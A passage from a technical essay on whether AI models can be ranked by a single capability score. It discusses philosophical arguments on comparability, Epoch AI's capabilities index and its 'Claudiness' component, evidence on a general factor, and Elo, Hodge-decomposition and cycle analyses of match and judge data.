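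Broome thinks that this settles the comparison, because if one side has some claim to be ahead and the other has none, the first is ahead. The all-rounder would then be more capable throughout the supposedly blurred region, and the edge would be sharp. Real gaps therefore need sharp edges. Since sharp edges are hard to believe in, Broome concludes that the whole middle range is vague. Defenders of gaps can reject the principle about claims, on which his argument depends. Having some claim to be ahead may not be enough when both claims are weak.

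On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because its first premise isn't true. It is indeterminate whether the coder is more capable than the translator. "More capable" has many acceptable precise meanings, for example one for each reasonable set of weights, and on each of them either one system is more capable or the two are tied.

The practical advice for vagueness is much the same as for a gap. An evaluator should assert only the comparisons that hold on every admissible meaning of "capable", like those that hold in every completion of a partial order. But the two views differ on the sentence "one of these systems is at least as capable as the other". It is false if there is a gap, but if there is only vagueness it is true on every precise meaning, even though nobody can say which system is at least as capable as the other.

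### The case for completeness

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend completeness for all comparative expressions, the claim that if two things can be assessed for some quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. They regard completeness as part of the logic of words such as "more", just as transitivity is. Someone told that John is "glofer" than Mary and that Mary is "glofer" than Fred can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

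One set of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Applied to capability, this means that anything capable is more capable than anything that isn't, which creates a problem for incomparability. Suppose the 90/30 system is incomparable with both the 50/50 and the 40/40 system, and that 50/50 meets some standard for being capable but 40/40 does not. If 90/30 meets the standard, it is more capable than 40/40. If it doesn't, it is less capable than 50/50. Either result contradicts the supposed incomparability, so if that incomparability holds, no standard could separate 50/50 from 40/40. That is hard to accept, because 50/50 is better on both tests.

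*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments and maintains that value incomparability is possible. For capability, one possible reply is that the 50/50 system meets a pass mark of 50 in translation and the 90/30 system doesn't, but this doesn't make the 50/50 system more capable overall. But Dorr and colleagues require a word to keep one meaning throughout an argument, and if "capable" means "capable at translation", the 50/50 system is more capable.

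Dorr and colleagues also discuss comparisons that join two qualities. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They don't count this as a counterexample to completeness, because the sentence makes two comparisons at once. A claim that one system dominates another likewise makes a separate comparison for each task, so there can be two systems where neither dominates the other even if completeness holds for "more capable".

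If Dorr and colleagues are right, the coder is either more capable than the translator, less capable, or equally capable, provided that "capable" has a single meaning on which both can be assessed. Their argument doesn't establish which of these is true, and they allow that comparatives are often vague. An evaluator who accepts their view still has no weights for the tasks, but a stated purpose can supply some. For an agency whose work is one-fifth coding and four-fifths translation, a weighted average gives the coder 42 and the translator 78.

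### Scores on different kinds of scale

Even an evaluator who is sure that an overall order exists must combine scores of different kinds. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, treat the dimensions of a concept as voters in an election, as earlier work on benchmarks treats tasks, and ask what happens when the dimensions are measured on different types of scale. Some dimensions give only an order, such as a judge's ranking of essays. Others use an interval scale, such as Elo ratings or temperature in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, zero is meaningful too, so a system that takes eight seconds takes twice as long as one that takes four.

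Suppose one system finishes 10 jobs a minute and another finishes 8, but a judge prefers the second system's essays. If first place with the judge counts as 2 and second place as 1, adding this to the jobs per minute gives totals of 11 and 10, and the faster system leads. If first place counts as 5 instead, the totals are 11 and 13, and the slower system leads. Both scorings fit the judgement equally well, because the judge only ranked the essays.

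This problem is general. Anna Khmelnitskaya has proved that no method can combine dimensions on different types of scale into a complete and transitive order while meeting a set of plausible conditions. One could conclude that many concepts with several dimensions have no overall version, so that a system can be more capable in some respect but never more capable overall.

Hedden and Nebel resist this conclusion. They argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement and of how measurement limits the ways to combine dimensions. If they are right, a mixture of seconds, ratings and rankings does not by itself rule out an overall order of capability. They also consider two other ways to avoid the conclusion, but find both unattractive. Discarding information, for example by reducing speeds to a ranking, ignores facts that may matter. Adding information, for example by scoring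 each essay by the number of essays ranked below it, is arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel do not recommend a particular way to construct an overall order, and they doubt that any one method suits every concept.

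## How far does one number describe current language models?

Several organisations rank AI models by overall capability, whether or not such an order exists. A well-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It gives each language model one number based on its scores on dozens of benchmarks. The method assumes a single underlying ability, and the scores show how much that ability leaves unexplained.

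### How the index is fitted

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because old and new models rarely take the same tests. A benchmark often stops separating the best models within months or years, and a harder one replaces it. Their solution is to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the model's predicted score is

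1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's slope. This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

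The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three or fewer benchmark results. They then fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes that kept the squared prediction errors small. Two models with no benchmark in common still get comparable numbers if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

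The formula doesn't fix the zero point, and neither does Elo's. It doesn't fix the unit either, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now publishes the index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

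If every slope is positive, the formula predicts that a model with a higher index dominates one with a lower index, scoring higher on every benchmark. Any incomparable pair therefore appears as a prediction error.

Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. Predictions from that number are still fairly good, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

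Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic's models are more heavily optimised for code and Google DeepMind's for image tasks.

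Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 might have a mathematics index of 160, meaning its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general index of 160.

The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the same questions count about twice as much.

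### "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis looks for patterns that the index misses. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. (These components have nothing to do with the cyclic component of match results.)

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation. The weights he lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

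The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Burnham called the pattern "Claudiness".

This component was only borderline significant when he compared it with components from random data. He also had to fill in missing scores using scores from similar models, which could strengthen or blur the pattern. But it agrees with the errors in the index and with Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, so it is probably more than noise.

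Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have one deep ability that raises performance on everything as it improves, or they may have many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

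The difference matters whenever someone uses the index beyond its own benchmarks. A deep ability would carry over to untested tasks, but separate abilities would carry over only as far as developers had trained for those tasks.

### One strong factor, and what it may be

Other data sets also have a strong common factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

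A common factor may reflect the choice of models as much as the structure of their abilities. Epoch AI points out that models released many years apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark, so a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded from Open LLM Leaderboard results that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size.

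Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the idea on more recent models. Zhu used data from 6 July 2026 on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. After Zhu removed sparse entries, 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks remained. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve.

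Among these 96, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and no other component was larger than random data would produce. The first component also followed release date closely, and date alone explained about half of its variation.

Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or the use of software tools. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. But under that rule, a group of tests counts as a factor only if it shares enough variation to stand out, and a smaller difference could still help predict scores.

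To check this, Zhu hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. With ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors 81%. Overall, the improvement was too consistent to be chance, though one of the four benchmarks did not show a clear gain by itself.

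The result reversed with tree learners, which make predictions by repeatedly dividing the models into groups. With these, the three factors predicted the economic benchmarks worse than the average did. The linear methods were more accurate on both sets of predictions, which is a reason to prefer them, but Zhu had not chosen a method before the analysis. The three factors also improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

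### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the common factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. He divided models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using one general-knowledge test, two mathematics tests and a coding test.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
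| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64% is the most striking result, but it has almost no statistical support. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. If only four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still be roughly 60% on average. We therefore cannot tell from the 64% figure whether the common factor is weaker or absent.

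The evidence for the earlier decline is only slightly better. When Krakauer added a test of graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each of which included seven models. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the older tests. When most models score near the top, small errors make up more of the remaining variation, so correlations can fall even if models have not become more specialised.

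When the periods are pooled, however, the first component's share of the variance on the four tests stayed above 90% as Krakauer added models in order of release. Part of that share comes from general progress, because later models did better on everything. On the five tests, removing a straight-line time trend lowered the share from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. Five deviations from an average must add up to zero, and if they vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off in which improving one skill weakens another.

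Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding. This suggests two groups of related skills, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Why a strong factor leaves many pairs unranked

Two models can be incomparable even when the first component accounts for 79% of the variation, because a single test on which the generally weaker model scores higher is enough to prevent dominance. Such a test becomes more likely as the number of tests grows.

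Suppose two models are random draws from the same population, and their scores on m tasks are independent. The first model leads on every task with probability (1/2)^m, and so does the second. The chance that the pair is comparable is therefore 2 × (1/2)^m, or 2^(1−m), which is 1 in 2,048 for twelve tasks.

Two models are much more likely to be comparable when scores are correlated across tasks. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5. The first model's lead on task j is then G + Eⱼ, where G is its lead in general ability and Eⱼ is its lead in the skill specific to that task. G and the Eⱼ are independent, and they have the same distribution because the correlation is 0.5.

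The first model leads on every task if each Eⱼ is greater than −G, which means −G is the smallest of m + 1 independent draws from one distribution. The probability of this is 1/(m + 1). The second model leads on every task if −G is the largest, which is equally likely. The chance that the pair is comparable is therefore 2/(m + 1), or about 15% for twelve tasks.

There is no such simple formula for the correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data, but a numerical calculation gives 42% for twelve tasks. (This treats 0.79 as an ordinary correlation. Converting it from a rank correlation raises the result to about 44%.)

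| Tasks | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 68% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 15% | 42% |

Even with a common factor this strong, more than half of all pairs would be incomparable on twelve tests. The correlation would have to be about 0.994 for nine in ten pairs to be comparable. In Krakauer's second period, when the common factor was strongest, the average correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, the same calculation gives about a quarter of pairs as incomparable on his four tests.

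Most comparable pairs have one model far ahead in general ability. At a correlation of 0.79, two models with exactly the same general ability have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being comparable on twelve tests, the same as if the tests were independent. If their general abilities differ by one standard deviation of the gaps between random pairs, the stronger model leads on every test about 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, it almost always does.

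This explains how the index can summarize the data well and still settle few of the comparisons that buyers care about. It easily separates a new model from one released three years earlier, but buyers usually choose between models of about the same age. Adjusting for model size also weakens the correlations. Zhu reports that when Kearns did this, the average correlation in the data fell from 0.64 to 0.48. At a correlation of 0.5, only about one pair of models in seven is comparable on twelve tests.

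These percentages are estimates from a simple model. Real scores do not follow a normal distribution exactly, and some pairs of tests agree more than others. The calculation also counts every lead, even one within measurement error. A direct count of dominance among Zhu's 96 complete profiles would give a more reliable answer for that set.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Two leading models from September 2026 are incomparable because each outscores the other on at least one benchmark. In OpenAI's comparison table for its GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, while Astra scored 57.2% with tools. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a group of mathematics problems, Astra solved two and Fable solved none.

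Fable's lead of 7.8 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam is unlikely to be luck. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so the standard error of the difference is around 1.4 points. OpenAI also had no reason to favor a competitor, though differences in tools or settings could have affected the result.

Astra's lead on the Erdős problems is much less certain. If each of the two solved problems had been equally likely to be solved by either model, Astra would have solved both a quarter of the time. The published scores are incomparable, but the Erdős problems alone are weak evidence that Astra is really better at mathematics.

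Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, later in September, so the example describes two leading models at one date.

### Order and distance

A number can rank systems correctly and still misrepresent the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This claim depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which determines how many points of capability correspond to a rise from, say, 50% to 73% on a benchmark. Another rising curve could change these distances without changing the order of the models.

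Another measure of capability shows how large the difference can be. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers predict time horizons fairly well through the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

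with the result in minutes.

| Model | Capability on the original scale | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

Both columns give the same order. The two steps are nearly equal on the capability scale, at 0.49 and 0.56, but in minutes the second is about eight times as large as the first. Neither column is wrong, so which step was the bigger advance depends on what the distances are supposed to measure.

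Claims about acceleration have the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Stretching the part of the scale below the April 2024 level to about twice its length would make that rise steady and keep every model in the same order. The stretched scale would need different curves for the benchmarks, so the case for a real acceleration depends partly on how well the original curves fit.

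The researchers' method for detecting acceleration gave false positives 38% of the time on simulated data with steady progress. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible changes for further investigation.

A time lag depends less on the choice of scale. If a model has the same index as the best model of four months earlier, it is four months behind the frontier, and stretching the scale does not change that. The lag can still vary by task, because a model four months behind in mathematics may be ahead in coding.

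## Can a rating method report a cycle that is not there?

Rating each system with a single number nearly always leaves some results unexplained. For match results, the unexplained part is the cyclic component introduced earlier. Despite its name, this component can be large even when the players are perfectly ordered, with no cycle among them.

### Splitting match results in two

The method is the Hodge decomposition, named after the British mathematician William Hodge. Balduzzi and colleagues use it to analyse AI evaluations, in three steps:

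1. Turn each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 50% gives 0, 73% gives 1 and 27% gives −1.
2. Average each player's log-odds over all the players, counting a match against itself as 0. This average is the player's rating.
3. For each pair, subtract the difference in ratings from the log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic component.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. If a model's rating is its average log-odds against all three models, counting 0 against itself, then A's rating is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, B's is 0 and C's is −0.67.

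| Pairing | Log-odds | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C against A | −1 | −1.33 | 0.33 |

A beats C in 73% of their actual matches, but the last column on its own describes a cycle in which A has an edge over B, B over C, and C over A.

The curl of three players is the sum of their log-odds around the loop, here 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A pair's remainder is the sum of the curls it forms with each of the other players, divided by the total number of players. With three players, each remainder is therefore a third of the curl. Ratings fit all the results exactly if and only if every curl is zero.

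Three positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so a curl of zero rules out a cycle among those three players. A nonzero curl can occur without a cycle. In the example, ratings could fit all three results only if A's log-odds against C were 2, a win rate of 88%. The actual log-odds are 1, and the difference is the curl of 1. A beats C less often than the other two results would suggest, but still wins more than half the time, so there is no cycle.

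The averages in the second step match Elo ratings, apart from the units, when ratings fit the win rates exactly. Otherwise the two can differ, because Elo matches each player's total score, not its average log-odds. The first step fails if one player wins every game against another, as AlphaGo's policy-network version did against Zen, because the log-odds are then infinite.

### How large the remainder can be without a cycle

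The squared log-odds split exactly into a part due to ratings and a remainder, the cyclic component. In the example, the total is 3 and the remainder is 1/3, or a ninth of it. This share grows with the number of players, even when there are no cycles. If ten players are in strict order and the stronger player in every pair wins 73% of the time, the cyclic component is 27% of the total. The share approaches a third as more players are added.

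For three players, a share above two-thirds guarantees a cycle and a share below one-third rules one out. Between those limits, the share does not settle the question:

- A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 52%. The cyclic component is 61% of the total, but the order is intact.
- A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 52% and C beats A 52%. The cyclic component is only 37% of the total, but the three players form a cycle.

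Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, propose an index that compares the sizes of the two parts. They call a game predominantly transitive if the index is below 1 and effectively intransitive if it is above 1. By this rule, the ordered players in the first case are effectively intransitive, with an index of 1.14, and the cycle in the second is predominantly transitive, with an index of 0.82. The index is still useful for studying how well Elo works, which is its main purpose, but it is not a test for cycles.

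One of their examples shows that the remainder also depends on the choice of scale. Three people play rock-paper-scissors using only Rock and Scissors, and a coin toss decides draws. The first plays Rock 75% of the time, the second 50% and the third 25%. Playing more Rock is always better, so the players rank in that order. The first player beats the second 62.5% of the time, the second beats the third 62.5% of the time, and the first beats the third 75% of the time.

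The leads add up exactly when measured as percentage points above 50 (12.5 + 12.5 = 25), but not when measured in log-odds, where the curl is about −0.08. An analyst using win rates would find no cyclic component, while one using log-odds would find a small one in the same games. A real cycle depends only on who wins each pairing, so it appears on both scales.

### Ordered players whom Elo misranks

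A game can thus be transitive without being additive: the players have a clear order, but A's lead over B and B's lead over C do not sum to A's lead over C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can even put the players of such a game in the wrong order.

Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A beats everyone, so the order is A, B, C. But if all pairs meet equally often, Elo ranks them by total score. A's total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and B's is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, so Elo puts B first. More generally, if A beats each of the others at rate g and B beats C at rate d, Elo puts B above A whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. This is true for a sixth of the possible combinations of g and d between 50% and 100%.

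B wins more games overall, so its higher rating is right for some purposes, but it wrongly makes B the favourite against A. A wrong favourite therefore doesn't prove that there is a cycle either.

Bertrand and colleagues solve the problem by giving each player two numbers, strength and consistency. The log-odds that one player beats another are the difference in their strengths multiplied by both consistencies. As long as every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. The following numbers reproduce all three results in the example:

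| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.94 | 0.07 |
| B | 1.47 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is the strongest player but performs inconsistently. In this model, a highly consistent player wins more often against weaker opponents and loses more often to stronger ones.

The researchers applied their method to more than 4.7 million games between strong chess players on Lichess and more than 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs of players who had met many times. For chess, the fitted numbers formed a complete order when every pair included had played more than 80 games. The StarCraft results were less orderly, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

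Bertrand and colleagues conclude that both games are transitive, but their definition does not rule out cycles. Any table of results can be written as a sum of disc games, the contests on a circle described earlier, and at most one of these is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest disc game is, but the smaller ones could still reverse close results and create cycles. Limiting the analysis to frequent rivals also leaves out most pairs of players.

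The individual disc games can also mislead in the other direction. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that a perfectly ordered set of players can break down into exactly two disc games that are both cyclic. Someone who inspected only the disc games would find two cycles, although the full set of players has none. This can happen because the breakdown depends on the size of each lead, whereas a cycle depends only on which player leads.

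To fix this, Vadori and Savani compress the leads before fitting Elo, so that a 55% win rate counts almost as much as a 95% one, and reverse the compression afterwards. In the example above, A then has two wins, B one and C none, which restores the correct order. They prove that enough compression always works when the players are in strict order. However, a narrow lead from a few lucky games also counts almost as much as a large one.

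### The schedule can change the ratings

When leads do not add up, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove that for any such set of players, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. In the first example, where the stronger player always wins 73% of the time, leaving out one pairing gives three different pictures:

| Pairing left out | Final order |
|---|---|
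| A against C | A first, B second, C third |
| B against C | A first, B and C level |
| A against B | A and B level, C last |

The players are in strict order throughout, and the win rates never change. In the second row, for example, A has the same lead over B as over C, and no other games distinguish B from C.

Hamilton and colleagues also show that each fixed schedule has exactly one set of final ratings if a chain of matches connects all the players. So ratings that settle down over time are not evidence that one scale fits the results. Comparing the ratings from two different schedules is a better test, although a difference could come from a cycle or from leads that are not additive.

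### Agents against tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues extend the same analysis to test scores by treating each task as a player. An agent's skill is its average score, and a task's difficulty is how far scores on it fall below the overall average. A cyclic component is again whatever these averages do not explain. Suppose two agents take two tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
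| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The first agent is 0.1 above the overall average of 0.6, and task 1 is 0.15 easier than average. The predicted score is therefore 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the actual 0.9 leaves a remainder of 0.05. The other three scores work out in the same way:

| Agent | Remainder on task 1 | Remainder on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
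| First | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The first agent dominates the second, so the two are comparable and there is no cycle. The remainder comes from the first agent's uneven lead, which is 0.3 on task 1 and 0.1 on task 2. If the lead were the same on both tasks, the remainder would be zero. Statisticians call this unevenness an interaction between agent and task.

In this mathematics, "cyclic" means a loop from the first agent to task 1, to the second agent, to task 2, and back to the first agent. The agents never play each other, and the method compares them only by their average scores, which cannot form a cycle.

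The remainder also cannot distinguish dominance from incomparability. If the first agent scored 0.7 and 0.5 and the second scored 0.6 on both tasks, the remainders would again be plus or minus 0.05, but neither agent would dominate the other. An evaluator has to compare the original scores task by task to find out which case applies.

### When equal ratings hide a cycle

A rating method can also miss a cycle that exists. Rock, Paper and Scissors get the same ratings as three evenly matched players, so both groups look tied from the ratings alone.

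The curl distinguishes the two cases. It is zero for the evenly matched players, but if each member of the cycle wins 90% of its games against the next, each log-odds is 2.2 and the curl is 6.6. The ratings then account for none of the log-odds, which are entirely in the remainder.

Entering a second copy of one player also distinguishes a cycle from evenly matched players, because it changes the ratings in a cycle, as shown earlier, but leaves the ratings of evenly matched players the same.

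Some methods are designed to give the members of a cycle equal ratings. Vadori and Savani trained a neural network to do this and applied it to 20 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The network gave the top seven versions separate ratings, the next 12 a shared rating, and the last version, which lost to all the others, a lower one. The 12 share a rating because a single cycle runs through all of them.

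A shared rating like this can exaggerate the disorder. If 12 players are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, a cycle runs through all 12 and they all get the same rating, even though 65 of the 66 results agree with the original order. The length of a cycle is therefore a poor guide to how much it disrupts a ranking, and a report should also state how many results would have to change to remove the cycle.

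### What extra numbers add

The extended form of Elo described earlier gives each player one pair of extra numbers besides the rating. Its general form, multidimensional Elo, allows several pairs, so that the log-odds that A beats B are

r_A − r_B + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + (a₃b₄ − a₄b₃) + …

Each bracket is one disc game, so each extra pair of numbers adds a way for an advantage to depend on the opponent. With enough pairs, the formula can reproduce any set of log-odds.

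For the eight Go programs discussed earlier, adding a pair of numbers to each program's rating reduced the overall error (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35. For the three programs in the cycle, every predicted win rate was within about five percentage points of the actual one. But the formula used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, so a closer fit to the same results is weak evidence of a real pattern.

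Predicting hidden results is a stronger test. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a wide range of games and predicted them from the rest. On average, their disc games predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo did, while using fewer numbers per player. They also tested an equal mix of an Elo game and a disc game. There, the mean squared error on the hidden results was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for one disc game and 0.0025 for two disc games.

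A fitted model can have nonzero extra numbers without containing a cycle, as in the example of the players within a half circle. To look for a cycle, an analyst has to work out the favourite in each pairing and check whether the favourites form a loop.

### Models that drop the assumption of a ranking

Statisticians have also built models that do not start from a rating for each player. In a 2016 model, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims gave each player one set of numbers for attack and another for defence. A's advantage over B depends on how A's attack matches B's defence, minus how B's attack matches A's defence. The analyst chooses how many numbers are in each set.

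Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate the whole table of log-odds at once. They limit its nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns in the table. With a low limit, a few strong patterns have to explain most of the results, so the model can estimate log-odds for pairs that never met. They chose the limit by checking predictions on matches they had set aside, then tested the model on a further 30% of the data.

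| Data | Players | Pairs that had met | Correct predictions, new model | Correct predictions, ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 2010–2016 | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis, 2000–2018 | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The improvement for StarCraft is evidence that ratings miss something real about the game. For tennis, ratings did slightly better. Lee and Chen suggest that professionals have to be well-rounded because opponents quickly exploit any weakness, though tennis may also have patterns too weak to detect in these data.

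They report that 70% of all groups of three StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. A violation need not be a cycle, because the condition is much stricter than the absence of a cycle. It requires each player to do better against the weaker of the other two than against the stronger, so doing equally well against both counts as a violation. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 73% of the time. These players form no cycle, but they violate the condition because A does equally well against B and C.

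In a large field where every pair has a favourite, at most about a quarter of all groups of three can be cycles. In every other group, one player beats the other two. Such groups are fewest when everyone beats exactly half the field, and even then they make up about three-quarters of all groups. So at least 45 percentage points of the 70% that Lee and Chen count are not cycles. Nearly all the groups also include at least one pair that never played, so the model had to estimate that pair's result.

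This also explains how Bertrand and colleagues could call StarCraft transitive using data from the same website. They asked whether the largest pattern in the results is an ordering, while Lee and Chen asked whether every group obeys a strict rule about the sizes of the leads. Both answers can be right, and neither measures how many cycles there are.

### A check for three different problems

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator should first check the type of data. If the data are test scores, the evaluator should compare each pair of agents task by task. A remainder in such data means only that the leads are uneven. Two agents are incomparable if each is ahead on at least one task. Agents cannot form a cycle from test scores alone, because a cycle also requires a rule for picking winners, such as the majority-of-tasks rule.

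If the data are match results, the evaluator should draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pairing and look for a closed loop before fitting ratings. If every pair has met and has a winner, checking each group of three is enough. The curl is useful only after that, to check whether ratings also match the sizes of the leads.

| Data | Remainder or curl | Direct check | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
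| Matches | Zero | No loop | Ratings fit |
| Matches | Not zero | No loop | Leads do not add up |
| Matches | Not zero | Loop | Cycle |
| Test scores | Not zero | One agent dominates | Uneven lead |
| Test scores | Not zero | Each agent leads somewhere | Incomparable |

Luck can produce both a curl and a loop, so each needs its own test. The standard error of a log-odds estimated from N games with win rate p is about 1/√(Np(1 − p)). With 100 games per pair and win rates of 73%, the standard error is 0.23 for each pair's log-odds and 0.39 for the curl. A curl of 1 would be clear evidence that the leads do not add up.

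Evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its least certain result, because there is no cycle if any one of the winners is wrong. If each player wins 60% of its games against the next, each pair needs about 70 games for every result to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. A pair with a 52% win rate needs about 1,700 games. An evaluator who searches many groups of players for a cycle should set a stricter threshold.

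## When a judge compares models, whose cycle is it?

The checks in the previous section can show that a cycle exists, but not what caused it. In Go, the rules decide who won, so a reliable cycle comes from the players. Rankings of language models are usually based on the verdicts of a judge, a person or another model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A cycle in those verdicts may come from the judge, the mix of prompts or luck.

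### Three sources of the same loop

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on many prompts. A wins most of its comparisons with B, B wins most with C, and C wins most with A.

Given three fixed answers to a single prompt, the judge may be inconsistent, preferring A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. *ELSPR* (2025) describes two situations in which a model used as a judge is prone to this. In one, the answers differ by less than the judge can perceive. In the other, the judge prefers whichever answer is ahead on two of three criteria, such as richness, rigour and vividness. The first kind of cycle should come and go when the judge repeats the comparisons, while the second should persist.

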